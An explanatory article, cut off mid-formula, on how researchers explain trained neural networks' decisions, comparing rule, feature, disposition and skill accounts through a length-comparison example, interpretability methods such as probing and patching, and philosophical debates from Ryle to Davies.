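# Kinds of explanation for the decisions of trained neural networks

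## What it means to explain a network's decision

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many small arithmetic steps, using numbers set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. Such networks sort images, play board games and, as large language models, write text. Explaining a network's decision means answering the question "Why did it give that output?", and researchers answer it in quite different ways. Some explanations state a rule that the network carries out, some name the properties that it represents internally, some describe a tendency that it acquired in training, and some credit it with a skill that no short statement captures. People can give all four kinds of explanation for the same output, and it is often unclear whether the explanations conflict.

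### Networks and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. With inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and 1, the sum is 3.5, which the neuron outputs unchanged. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each input.

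A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In the standard design, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it, every layer has two parts. An attention block carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, made of neurons like the one above, works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running total:

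$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

The final total yields a probability for every possible next token. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask how much any one block contributed to it.

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes the ordinary case of training, which starts with a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs, such as photographs labelled with the names of the animals in them. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to the correct ones, and researchers then test the model on examples held back from training. For a language model, the correct output is the token that came next in some real text. The model learns to predict this token in pre-training, and further training, called post-training, shapes it into an assistant.

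People choose a network's number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the wiring, the learning algorithm and the measure of error that training reduces (Kästner and Crook, 2024, *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*). But nobody specifies how the trained network gets from an input to an output. The structure that determines this emerges in training, and it is what needs explaining.

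A network's decisions can be hard to explain even when its weights are public. The French company Mistral released the trillion parameters of its Large 4 model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so anyone with the hardware can now write out every multiplication behind any answer the model gives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such a record the "straightforward explanation". It is complete and accurate, and amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output. They still judge it a poor explanation because it compresses nothing, covers only one input at a time, and cannot be used to predict the output for a new input without running the whole model again.

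### Three things to explain

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked language models, "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Suppose a model wrongly answers "110 cm".

Someone may want that single output explained. They still need to specify a contrast, because a why-question usually asks why one thing happened rather than another. Räz borrows an example from philosophy, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress falls on Adam, the answer might be that nobody else was there, but if it falls on the apple, the answer might be that there was pie but he is on a diet. Similarly, asking why the output was "110 cm" rather than "1.2 m" is a question about comparing lengths, while asking why it was "110 cm" rather than a full sentence is about the style of answer that post-training rewarded.

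The thing to explain may also be a pattern across inputs, such as the model often going wrong when the two lengths differ by less than a tenth. A good explanation of one output may not explain the pattern. Kästner and Crook describe an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label correctly shows what influenced that output, but it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on labels at all. On closer study, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which let them explain the mistake and expect it in other labelled pictures.

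The third candidate is the model's competence, its general ability to compare lengths, including those of pairs that nobody has tried. Competence is harder to establish than a list of outputs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) draws on cognitive scientists' distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on an occasion). A model may have the ability and still fail because of how a question is phrased, so a few wrong answers do not settle whether it is competent.

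### Four frames, one question

An explanatory frame is a general kind of explanation, and it settles what counts as an answer. The length question brings out four.

In the rule frame, the network carries out a general procedure that yields the output from stated conditions. Here the model converts both lengths to a common unit, gets 1.10 m and 1.20 m, and names the larger. Sasaki and colleagues write the correct comparison as a margin, where $r$ is a numeral and $s$ the size of its unit in metres:

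$$\text{margin} = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, the formula gives 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The minus sign means that the second length is larger, and the small magnitude means that the two lengths are close. For a rule account to be correct, the model must go through the formula's steps as well as give answers that agree with it.

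A feature is a property or concept that some internal component encodes and the network uses. A feature account names the features behind the answer. The same correct margin can come from different features. Its terms can be grouped as two lengths on a shared scale, 0.04 and 0.08, with the second subtracted from the first, or as a difference between numerals, 1.96, plus a difference between units, −2. Both groupings total −0.04. A model that worked exactly could use either pair of quantities and give the same answers, so a feature account needs evidence from inside the network.

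The word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for the part of the network that carries information (a neuron, or a particular combination of activations) and for what the information is about ("the left numeral is larger"). Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. A researcher can know that a model represents something without knowing which component carries it, or find an active component without knowing what it represents.

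A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions hold, whether or not they ever do. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The model might be disposed to favour the larger numeral whenever the two lengths are nearly equal, which would lead us to expect "110 cm". This kind of explanation doesn't describe internal steps, though it often refers back to training. For example, Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. Their explanation is that 30 is probably more common than 29 in ordinary text, which pre-training rewards a model for predicting.

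The last kind of explanation appeals to skill, a graded competence that is gained through training on cases, shows in fitting responses, and need not involve a stated rule. Someone who judges by eye which of two sticks is longer is reliable when the lengths differ a lot and unreliable when they nearly match, and may have no procedure to report. On a skill account, the model compares lengths in roughly this way, and its answer is explained by the cases it was trained on. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) offers a method for recovering the contribution of those cases from a network's internal representations. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) goes further and calls the search for rules in such systems "nonsensical".

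### Different errors

Several answers together distinguish the accounts better than one, which rarely does so alone. If the model had answered "1.2 m", it might have converted the units, chosen the larger unit, or judged a close case well. The table shows what one specific version of each account predicts for three comparisons. The margins for 110 cm and 130 cm against 1.2 m are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign (−0.04 and +0.03), while 500 cm and 3 km are far apart.

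| Account | 110 cm or 1.2 m | 130 cm or 1.2 m | 500 cm or 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: convert to metres, then compare | right | right | right |
| Features: which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, with the unit counting for more | right | wrong | right |
| Disposition: favours the larger numeral when the lengths are nearly equal | wrong | right | no forecast |
| Skill: reliable in proportion to the margin | shaky | shaky | right |

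The feature row reflects that all three questions have the larger numeral on the left and the larger unit on the right. A model that uses only those two facts cannot tell the questions apart, so it must choose the right-hand length every time, which is wrong for 130 cm.

Other versions of each account would give different entries in the table. For example, a model whose rule took a foot to be ten inches would wrongly judge every length between ten and twelve inches to be longer than a foot. Sasaki and colleagues found that actual models become less accurate as the margin nears zero, and that separate cues from numerals and units predict the models' preferences better than converted lengths do.

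Some of these accounts can be true together. A rule needs quantities to work on, so a rule account and a feature account often describe the same process at different levels of detail. Features can also explain dispositions. If the numeral counted for more than the unit, the model would tend to favour the larger numeral. Following a rule can also look like a graded skill from outside. If the model converts both lengths but holds the results only roughly, it will confuse 1.10 with 1.20 but never 5 with 3,000.

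The conflicts come from the stronger claims. If a model never represents the two lengths on a shared scale, it is not converting them to a common unit, however well it scores. If a model follows the correct rule exactly, it does not tend to err on close cases. And if a rough rule predicts everything the model does, including its mistakes, then a short statement can capture the skill.

### Marr's three levels

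In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which one can study anything that processes information, and Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. A cash register, for example, does arithmetic, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps used to reach the solution, and the implementation level concerns the machinery that carries them out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the implementation level with sorting, which can be done by a laptop running Python code or by a person arranging index cards by hand.

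For the length question, the problem is to name the longer length. One procedure is to convert both lengths to metres, and another is to weigh the difference in numerals against the difference in units. The machinery is the particular set of weights and activations that carries out the procedure.

A rule account belongs to the algorithmic level because it describes a procedure. Saying only that the model names the longer length describes the problem and leaves the procedure unspecified. Feature accounts span two levels, since a feature's content belongs to the algorithm and its vehicle to the machinery, though Ku and colleagues allow that neural networks blur this line. Dispositions fit Marr's scheme less well. Like the computational level, they concern what the system does, but they include its characteristic mistakes, whereas Marr sought the ideal solution. A skill account also starts from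 performance on the problem. In its strong form, it adds that there may be no compact procedure to find at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues note that some advocates of neural networks as models of the human mind similarly argue that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation.

Sorting claims by level can dissolve a dispute. Researchers had given conflicting accounts of small networks trained on modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels, and finds a common solution at a more abstract level than the circuits on which earlier analyses had differed. (A circuit is a set of internal components, with their connections, that together produce a given behaviour.)

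### Tools for looking inside

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for studying a network's internals into observation and intervention. Intervention means deliberately changing the internals to see how the output changes.

Probing is an observational method. To find out whether a model represents which numeral is larger, a researcher runs it on a few thousand length questions, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a small separate classifier to read the larger numeral off them. If the classifier also succeeds on new questions, the activations contain that information. Zhang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe might equally well recover whether the first numeral is even, which is irrelevant to the answer.

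In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, then measures how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model switched to English when neurons active mainly for Chinese text were set to zero. If ablating some component made a model ignore units and always pick the larger numeral, that component would be a good candidate for where the model takes units into account in the comparison.

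Steering adds something. The researcher averages the activations over prompts that show some trait, subtracts the average over prompts that show its opposite, and adds the resulting list of numbers $v$ to the model's state while it runs:

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha v$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, pushing a model along a direction for happiness changes the tone of its reply even when the prompt is gloomy.

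An interchange intervention, which Zhang and colleagues also call patching, replaces one of a network's internal states with the state it had on another input. The researcher then checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In one experiment, researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" in a model's input, so that the model no longer gave "Seattle" as the likely answer. They then copied individual states back from a run without the noise to see which ones restored that answer.

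The method tests an explanation most strictly when the explanation predicts a specific new answer. Suppose a model computes a numeral difference and a unit difference and adds them. For 110 cm and 1.2 m these are 1.96 and −2, which total −0.04, and the answer is "1.2 m". In the question "Which is larger, 5 m or 3 m?" the unit difference is zero. If we replace the −2 with that zero and change nothing else, the total becomes 1.96, so the model should now answer "110 cm". A wrong explanation is unlikely to predict many such answers correctly, although interventions can themselves produce misleading effects.

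### What makes an explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to list qualities that give a reason to prefer one explanation to another. Four standards, three of them from that list, matter most when judging explanations of networks.

An explanation should predict how the network will answer in new cases. Fitting the answers that prompted it is weak evidence for the explanation, just as high accuracy on training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that precise predictions are better than vague ones because they rule out more. For example, "the model struggles with close comparisons" is consistent with almost any result, but a prediction that the model will compare 130 cm with 1.2 m incorrectly and 110 cm with 1.2 m correctly would be wrong if either result differed.

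An explanation should also correctly predict the effects of interventions. Williams and colleagues consider this a main strength of mechanistic explanations, which show how parts together produce a behaviour, because someone who knows the parts knows what would change the result. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation's predicted output agrees with the network's. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the process that produced the output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction between matching a model's outputs and matching its internal steps. The two groupings of the margin have equal fidelity to a model that makes no errors, but at most one of them is faithful to it.

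The third standard is scope. An account that covers lengths and weights in both metric and imperial units is better than one that covers only centimetres and metres, provided the broader account is accurate across that range.

The last is brevity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure: the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The record of every multiplication fails on brevity, however accurate it is. Requiring brevity also discourages people from patching a failed account. If the model gets 130 cm wrong, a defender of the conversion rule can add "except with numerals above 120", and then another exception after the next mistake. Each exception makes the account fit the known cases, but it also makes the account longer and doesn't help it with new ones. There is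 a trade-off between accuracy and brevity, and the right balance depends partly on what someone wants the explanation for.

These standards apply differently to different frames. A disposition account makes no claim about internal steps, so it is tested mainly on new cases. Rule and feature accounts must also hold up under intervention. A skill account is the hardest to judge by these standards, since its strong form rules out a brief statement. It can still be tested, because it implies that accuracy rises smoothly with the margin on both sides of zero. A model that was perfect down to some small difference and then failed all at once would be evidence against it.

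## Arguments over rules, skill and tacit knowledge

The strong skill account holds that a competence may have no compact procedure behind it. It comes from philosophers who were thinking about people. Other philosophers replied that thought needs rules and structured symbols. Both sides relied mainly on argument. Their arguments can count as evidence about networks too, but some depend on steps that fail for networks or that nobody can check without looking inside one.

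### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argues against the "intellectualist" view that an action is intelligent only because the person considers a rule or principle for it. He points out that people can consider rules well or badly. A chess player, for example, has to pick a maxim that suits the position and see how it applies there. If picking well required first considering another rule, picking that rule well would require yet another, and no intelligent act could ever begin.

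Ryle adds that a clever chess player might teach a stupid one every maxim he can think of, and the stupid player might recite them all perfectly and still play badly. His second case, from Lewis Carroll, is a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher offers the extra premise that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that too and still doesn't see it, and adding more premises of the same sort never helps, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. Ryle concludes that "knowing a rule is knowing how," and that logicians extract their formulas from reasoning that people could already do.

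The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the premises that produce the regress:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
2. Whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate it.

Contemplating is also something one does, so it needs its own know-how, and the regress never ends. Ryle rejects the opening premise, but his critics reject the others. Someone who automatically turns a doorknob to leave a room uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without contemplating anything. A clumsy person who tumbles by accident uses no know-how, unlike a clown who tumbles on purpose. If contemplation can also happen unintentionally, it needs no know-how and the regress stops.

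Defenders of Ryle reply that remembering to check the blind spot when reversing can be intelligent even if the driver does not intend to remember, so the question of what makes it intelligent arises again. The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that automatic mechanisms end the regress, while *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that such mechanisms cannot adequately account for skilled action.

The dispute about people is still open, but the regress is a weak objection to explaining a network by rules. It would be a problem for a network that looked up a written rule and then had to work out how to apply it. A network whose weights make it convert two lengths and compare them has no such extra task, because its steps consist of multiplications and additions that the hardware simply performs. Ryle's argument does undermine the inference that a system follows a rule because it can state it.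 A language model that can state how to convert centimetres to metres may not use that method when it compares lengths, just as the chess pupil doesn't use his maxims to choose his moves.

Ryle gives less support to the strong skill account than one might expect, because he held that we can always in principle explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He denied only that the person must consult the explanation.

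### From novice to expert

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart gave a fuller account of how people move beyond following rules. They distinguished five stages, which *Intelligence without representation* (Hubert Dreyfus, 2002) illustrates with driving and chess.

| Stage | Driving | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Novice: applies rules to features anyone can recognise | Shifts to second gear at ten miles an hour | Exchanges pieces if the captures are worth more than the losses |
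| Advanced beginner: adds maxims about things learned from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
| Competent: chooses a plan and ignores what doesn't bear on it | Decides on an off-ramp whether to brake or ease off | Goes for the king and accepts weaknesses elsewhere |
| Proficient: sees the goal at once but works out how to reach it | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet curve, then chooses how to slow down | Sees that an attack is called for, then calculates it |
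| Expert: sees what to do | Slows down without deliberating | Can play well at five to ten seconds a move |

In the last step, a proficient player becomes an expert by learning to divide situations that once looked alike into smaller classes that each call for a different action. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. In his view, experts don't need to apply the rules they started with, even unconsciously.

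Neural networks seemed to fit this account. A trained network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, yet it stores no separate memory of each case and applies no theory that a programmer wrote. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, say that their model "cried out for connectionist implementation" (connectionism models the mind with neural networks). They thought a beginner's rules shape how an expert's brain develops, but nobody could find those rules there afterwards.

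Part of their evidence is that experts act fast, without effort and without noticing any rules. This is weak evidence about what happens inside, since a pocket calculator also follows rules quickly and without noticing them. They also point out that expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human experts, have failed to match those experts. But they concede that the view that experts follow rules unconsciously is "not provably mistaken". A list of 50,000 situations with a response to each is also a kind of rule set. It differs from a textbook in its length and in having conditions that are hard to put into words, like the sound of a straining engine.

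The brothers also saw a serious problem with networks. A trained network should treat new inputs as it treated old ones of the same type, but it is unclear what counts as the same type. They retell a legend about an army network that seemed to learn to spot tanks among trees, then failed on new photographs. The training pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. One can say that it failed to generalise, or that it generalised perfectly on a similarity nobody had in mind.

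A skill account of a network's decision, such as "it was trained on cases like this one", explains little until someone says how the cases are alike. Doing so usually means naming features that the network uses, so a skill account tends to need a feature account to complete it.

### Systematic thought and structured symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the mind cannot be a connectionist network at the level of thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, which they called systematicity. This follows if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do. If each thought were a single item without parts, being able to think one would be no reason to expect being able to think the other.

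Fodor and Pylyshyn compare thinking without structured representations to learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A tourist could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Giving a network features doesn't automatically solve this problem. Suppose it represents the thought that John loves the girl with three features, "John as lover", "loves" and "the girl as beloved". If these have no internal structure, "John as lover" is no more closely related to "John as beloved" than to "has a handle".

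Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a symbolic system might run on a neural network. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes the dilemma this leaves for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing structured symbols, they are not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

The weak point is the step from systematic behaviour to structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend it partly by arguing that there seems to be no other explanation. But a network trained on many sentences in both orders could learn to handle both without using any shared parts. If a language model correctly compares 110 cm with 1.2 m and also 1.2 m with 110 cm, it may be using structured symbols, or it may have memorised enough comparisons. Success on combinations that never occurred in training would be better evidence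 for their theory.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs. He agreed that a symbolic program models a novice following instructions well, because instructions use shared concepts and different people can carry them out in the same way. For skilled performance, he proposed a network whose units stand for properties finer than everyday concepts. One model of the English past tense, for example, represented "go" as a pattern over many small sound features.

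On this hypothesis, only a description of the units and their connections is complete, formal and precise. Descriptions in everyday concepts are incomplete, informal or only approximate. The network satisfies many soft constraints (numerical pushes towards or away from an answer), which together can produce behaviour that appears to follow a hard rule.

A made-up network for comparing lengths shows how this could happen. It adds the numeral difference and the unit difference from the margin formula, but multiplies the numeral difference by 0.98 instead of 1. For 110 cm and 1.2 m it gets 0.98 × 1.96 − 2, or about −0.08, and correctly picks 1.2 m. When it compares whole numbers of centimetres with 1.2 m, it gets only 121 to 131 wrong, and the weight of 0.98 explains these eleven errors. "It converts both lengths and compares them" is a good summary of the network's answers, but the network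 never converts anything, and a reader couldn't predict the errors from the summary.

Smolensky presented all this as a hypothesis to test and thought that a substantial assessment was probably at least a decade away. His disagreement with Fodor and Pylyshyn is partly about whether rules describe a network exactly, which researchers can check one network at a time. For a given network, a rule that matched its outputs on every input and predicted the effects of interventions would be evidence against his view, while small, regular departures from the rule, like those above, would be evidence for it.

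### Tacit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a position between storing a rule and merely behaving in line with it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains his account and applies it to language models. An expert system has explicit knowledge because it stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and retrieves it to answer questions. Mere conformity requires only that the system's answers match the rule, which is too easy to satisfy. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat".

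The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. He asked what makes one set of rules the one that guides their speech if several sets fit everything they do.

Davies argues that a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal mechanism is the common cause of all the behaviour the rule describes, even if the rule is not written anywhere in the system. The system's inputs and outputs must also have meanings, and the inputs the rule covers must share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

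Budding illustrates the idea with a toy network that names the cities where tourist sights are. Suppose two networks complete all five sentences below correctly. One has a single component for the Eiffel Tower's location. The other works like a lookup table, with a separate entry for every sentence. In each network, a researcher finds the component that produces the answer to the first sentence and changes it so that the answer becomes "Berlin".

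| Sentence to complete | Before | Common cause, after | Lookup table, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in … | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré Coeur is located in the city of … | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

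Both networks give the same original answers, so those answers can't distinguish them. After the change, the network with a common cause changes the tower's location in every sentence about it, whereas the lookup table changes only one answer. The Sacré Coeur serves as a control. If the answer about it had changed too, the researcher would have altered something that handles Paris in general.

Ryle mocked talk of "implicit" knowledge of rules as a "shuffle", but Davies can escape his objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that by knowledge-that Ryle meant considering rules in order to guide one's actions. A common cause inside a network operates without any rules being considered, so Ryle's regress does not arise.

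Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations (spread over many units) could have tacit knowledge. Such a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no property that would send both to one mechanism. Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict, and that for language models it is enough if the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, places inputs with similar meanings close together.

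That reply is incomplete, because two inputs can start with similar representations and still go through different processes. A standard language model gives a repeated word the same numbers at the start, and context changes them later, so repeated words may even meet Davies's stricter condition. Whatever the inputs share, someone still has to show that they reach a common mechanism.

Budding cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, published in 2022. They altered a feed-forward block in the middle of the language model GPT-J so that the model gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Such edits usually carried over to rewordings of the same fact and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that some models meet Davies's conditions.

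In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact elsewhere in a model worked about as well as editing it where Meng's team had located it. A successful edit therefore shows that researchers can install a new common cause of the model's answers, but the original answers may have depended on something elsewhere, perhaps spread over several layers. Each of these edits also concerns a single fact. To show that a model tacitly knows how to convert units, researchers would have to find one mechanism behind its comparisons of many different lengths.

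### Are the valuable abilities unexplainable?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, takes the skill frame about as far as it can go. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
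4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules fail to capture.

The evidence for step 4 is historical. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) recounts that experts very often couldn't tell the builders of expert systems what rules they used. This shows that the rules people collected were not enough, but not that every possible set of rules would fall short. A model's weights, written out together with its arithmetic, are instructions that reproduce the model exactly. If these count as human-readable rules, step 4 is false. If they are too long to count as readable, the argument shows at most that no readable set of rules reproduces the whole model.

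That weaker conclusion is plausible. Cheng mentions a 2025 theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs, a familiar trade-off between accuracy and brevity. But the theorem does not show where a model's value lies. Arithmetic, for example, is valuable, and short rules capture it exactly. Researchers have recovered compact algorithms for it from small trained networks.

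Cheng also argues that skills are hard to put into words because of how their conditions interact. In the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, a cook named Ding carves oxen with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng maintains that separate if-then rules cannot express this even in principle, because the conditions all determine one another continuously, not because there are too many of them.

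Things that depend on each other can have a short and exact description. If $x = y/2 + 1$ and $y = x/2 + 1$, each number depends on the other, and both must be 2. Smolensky used equations to describe networks in which all the units influence one another. The difficulty of describing a large model more likely comes from the number and irregularity of its dependencies, which is the kind of quantitative explanation that Cheng rejects.

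In Cheng's view, help from a more powerful AI system doesn't solve the problem either, since someone would then have to explain that system too. This resembles the regress that Ryle attacked, and it stops just as easily, because people can check an explanation by its predictions without being able to explain whoever or whatever produced it.

The most important question is about step 2, which treats explaining a model as finding rules for everything it does. Many explanations do less than that. The frequency of "30" in ordinary text helps explain why GPT-4 counted 30 letters better than 29, though it gives no procedure for counting. In the made-up network, the weight of 0.98 explains eleven wrong answers. If a model can't be expressed as short rules, we can't give one kind of explanation for the whole model at once, but other explanations may still be possible.

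*Deep Learning and Knowledge* argues more carefully that networks give us know-how but generally no rationale for it. In an example it borrows from Leibniz, ancient peoples had always seen day and night follow each other within twenty-four hours, but would have been wrong to expect the same near the poles. Astronomy later explained both the regularity and its exceptions, so a skill can lack a rationale for a long time and then acquire one. Cheng also grants that partial causal understanding of features and circuits is worth having, so the two sides are closer than Cheng's title suggests.

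### One correct decomposition or several

Even if partial explanations are acceptable, they might all be fragments of one correct account. Many researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms seem to hope so. Williams and colleagues quote a review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues that describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". On this view, a network has one true division into parts, regardless of what anyone wants to know about it.

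A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned list. The experimenter's choices affect how fine the list is, so one feature in a short list may become several in a longer one. Researchers who expect a single correct list see this splitting as a problem to fix.

Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientific understanding often needs several models suited to different aims. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. The firing of a neuron is a simple step in one account and a mechanism made of ion channels in a more detailed one. On this view, researchers should judge a division of a network into parts by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene. Coarse and fine divisions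 may both do this well.

Pluralism is convincing when explanations differ in their level of detail. One person can use an approximate rule to warn users about close comparisons while another studies the weights that cause the errors. But pluralism doesn't reconcile accounts that contradict each other at the same level. If two accounts disagree about whether a model puts two lengths on a shared scale when it answers a particular question, which one is correct doesn't depend on anyone's aims.

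No one has proved that networks have one correct decomposition, or that they don't. If independent methods kept finding the same parts, that would support the hope that there is one. Pluralism would gain support if different lists of parts predicted the effects of interventions equally well and never converged.

### What argument cannot settle

Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted that networks trained on the same cases can agree on all of them but respond completely differently to new ones, because of details such as their starting weights. Two networks could therefore compare a thousand pairs of lengths equally well, one by converting units and the other by weighing separate cues. A general argument about networks cannot establish which method a particular network uses.

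It also can't settle how long the shortest good description of a network is. Researchers who find a short rule can check it, but if they search a large model and find none, the rule may not exist or they may have missed it. They are most likely to get a definite answer for a network small enough that they can account for every step.

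## Rules recovered from small networks

Researchers looked for the rules behind networks' decisions long before they could trace a network's steps. They treated the network as a black box, recorded its outputs for many inputs and fitted readable rules to the results. The rules often predicted the network's outputs well, but they could describe a process quite different from the one inside it.

### Fitting rules from outside

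*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree (a series of tests that leads to an answer). Most tree-building algorithms learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, which run short as each test splits them into smaller groups. As *X-TREPAN* (2015) explains, TREPAN can always get more examples by giving the network new inputs and using its outputs as labels. It extends the tree wherever this most improves the tree's fidelity to the network. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), the tests can take the form "at least M of these N conditions hold".

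Craven and Shavlik's trees agreed closely with their networks and stayed readable. But rules can have high fidelity to a network even if someone wrote them without looking at it. If a network gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, the correct rules for the task have 95% fidelity to it, but they fail to reproduce any of its five mistakes. *NN2Rules* (2022) singles out fidelity on a network's errors as especially interesting because people often use explanations for debugging.

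Even perfect fidelity doesn't show how a network reaches its decisions. Suppose a network flags a loan application if it shows at least two of three warning signs: low income, high debt and a past default. TREPAN could express this as a single test, "at least 2 of these 3", which would match the network on all eight possible combinations. The test suggests that the network counts the signs, and one network might do that with a neuron that adds them up. Another might have three neurons, one for each pair of signs, and flag the application if any of them is active, without ever counting the signs. If we set this second network's neuron for income and debt to zero, it stops flagging applications with just those two signs but still flags the other two pairs, which nobody could predict from the tree.

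*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) calls black-box methods like TREPAN "pedagogical" and contrasts them with "decompositional" methods, which derive rules from the network's internal links. Newer black-box methods share TREPAN's limitation. LIME, for example, varies one input slightly and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that such methods measure how sensitive the output is to the input but don't show how the model computes its answer.

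### Addition on a circle

The best evidence that a network can carry out a rule internally comes from addition modulo a prime number $p$, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by $p$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the standard language-model design, to do this for $p = 113$. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

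The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It starts by turning each number into an angle:

$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{p}, \qquad \theta_b = \frac{2\pi k b}{p}$$

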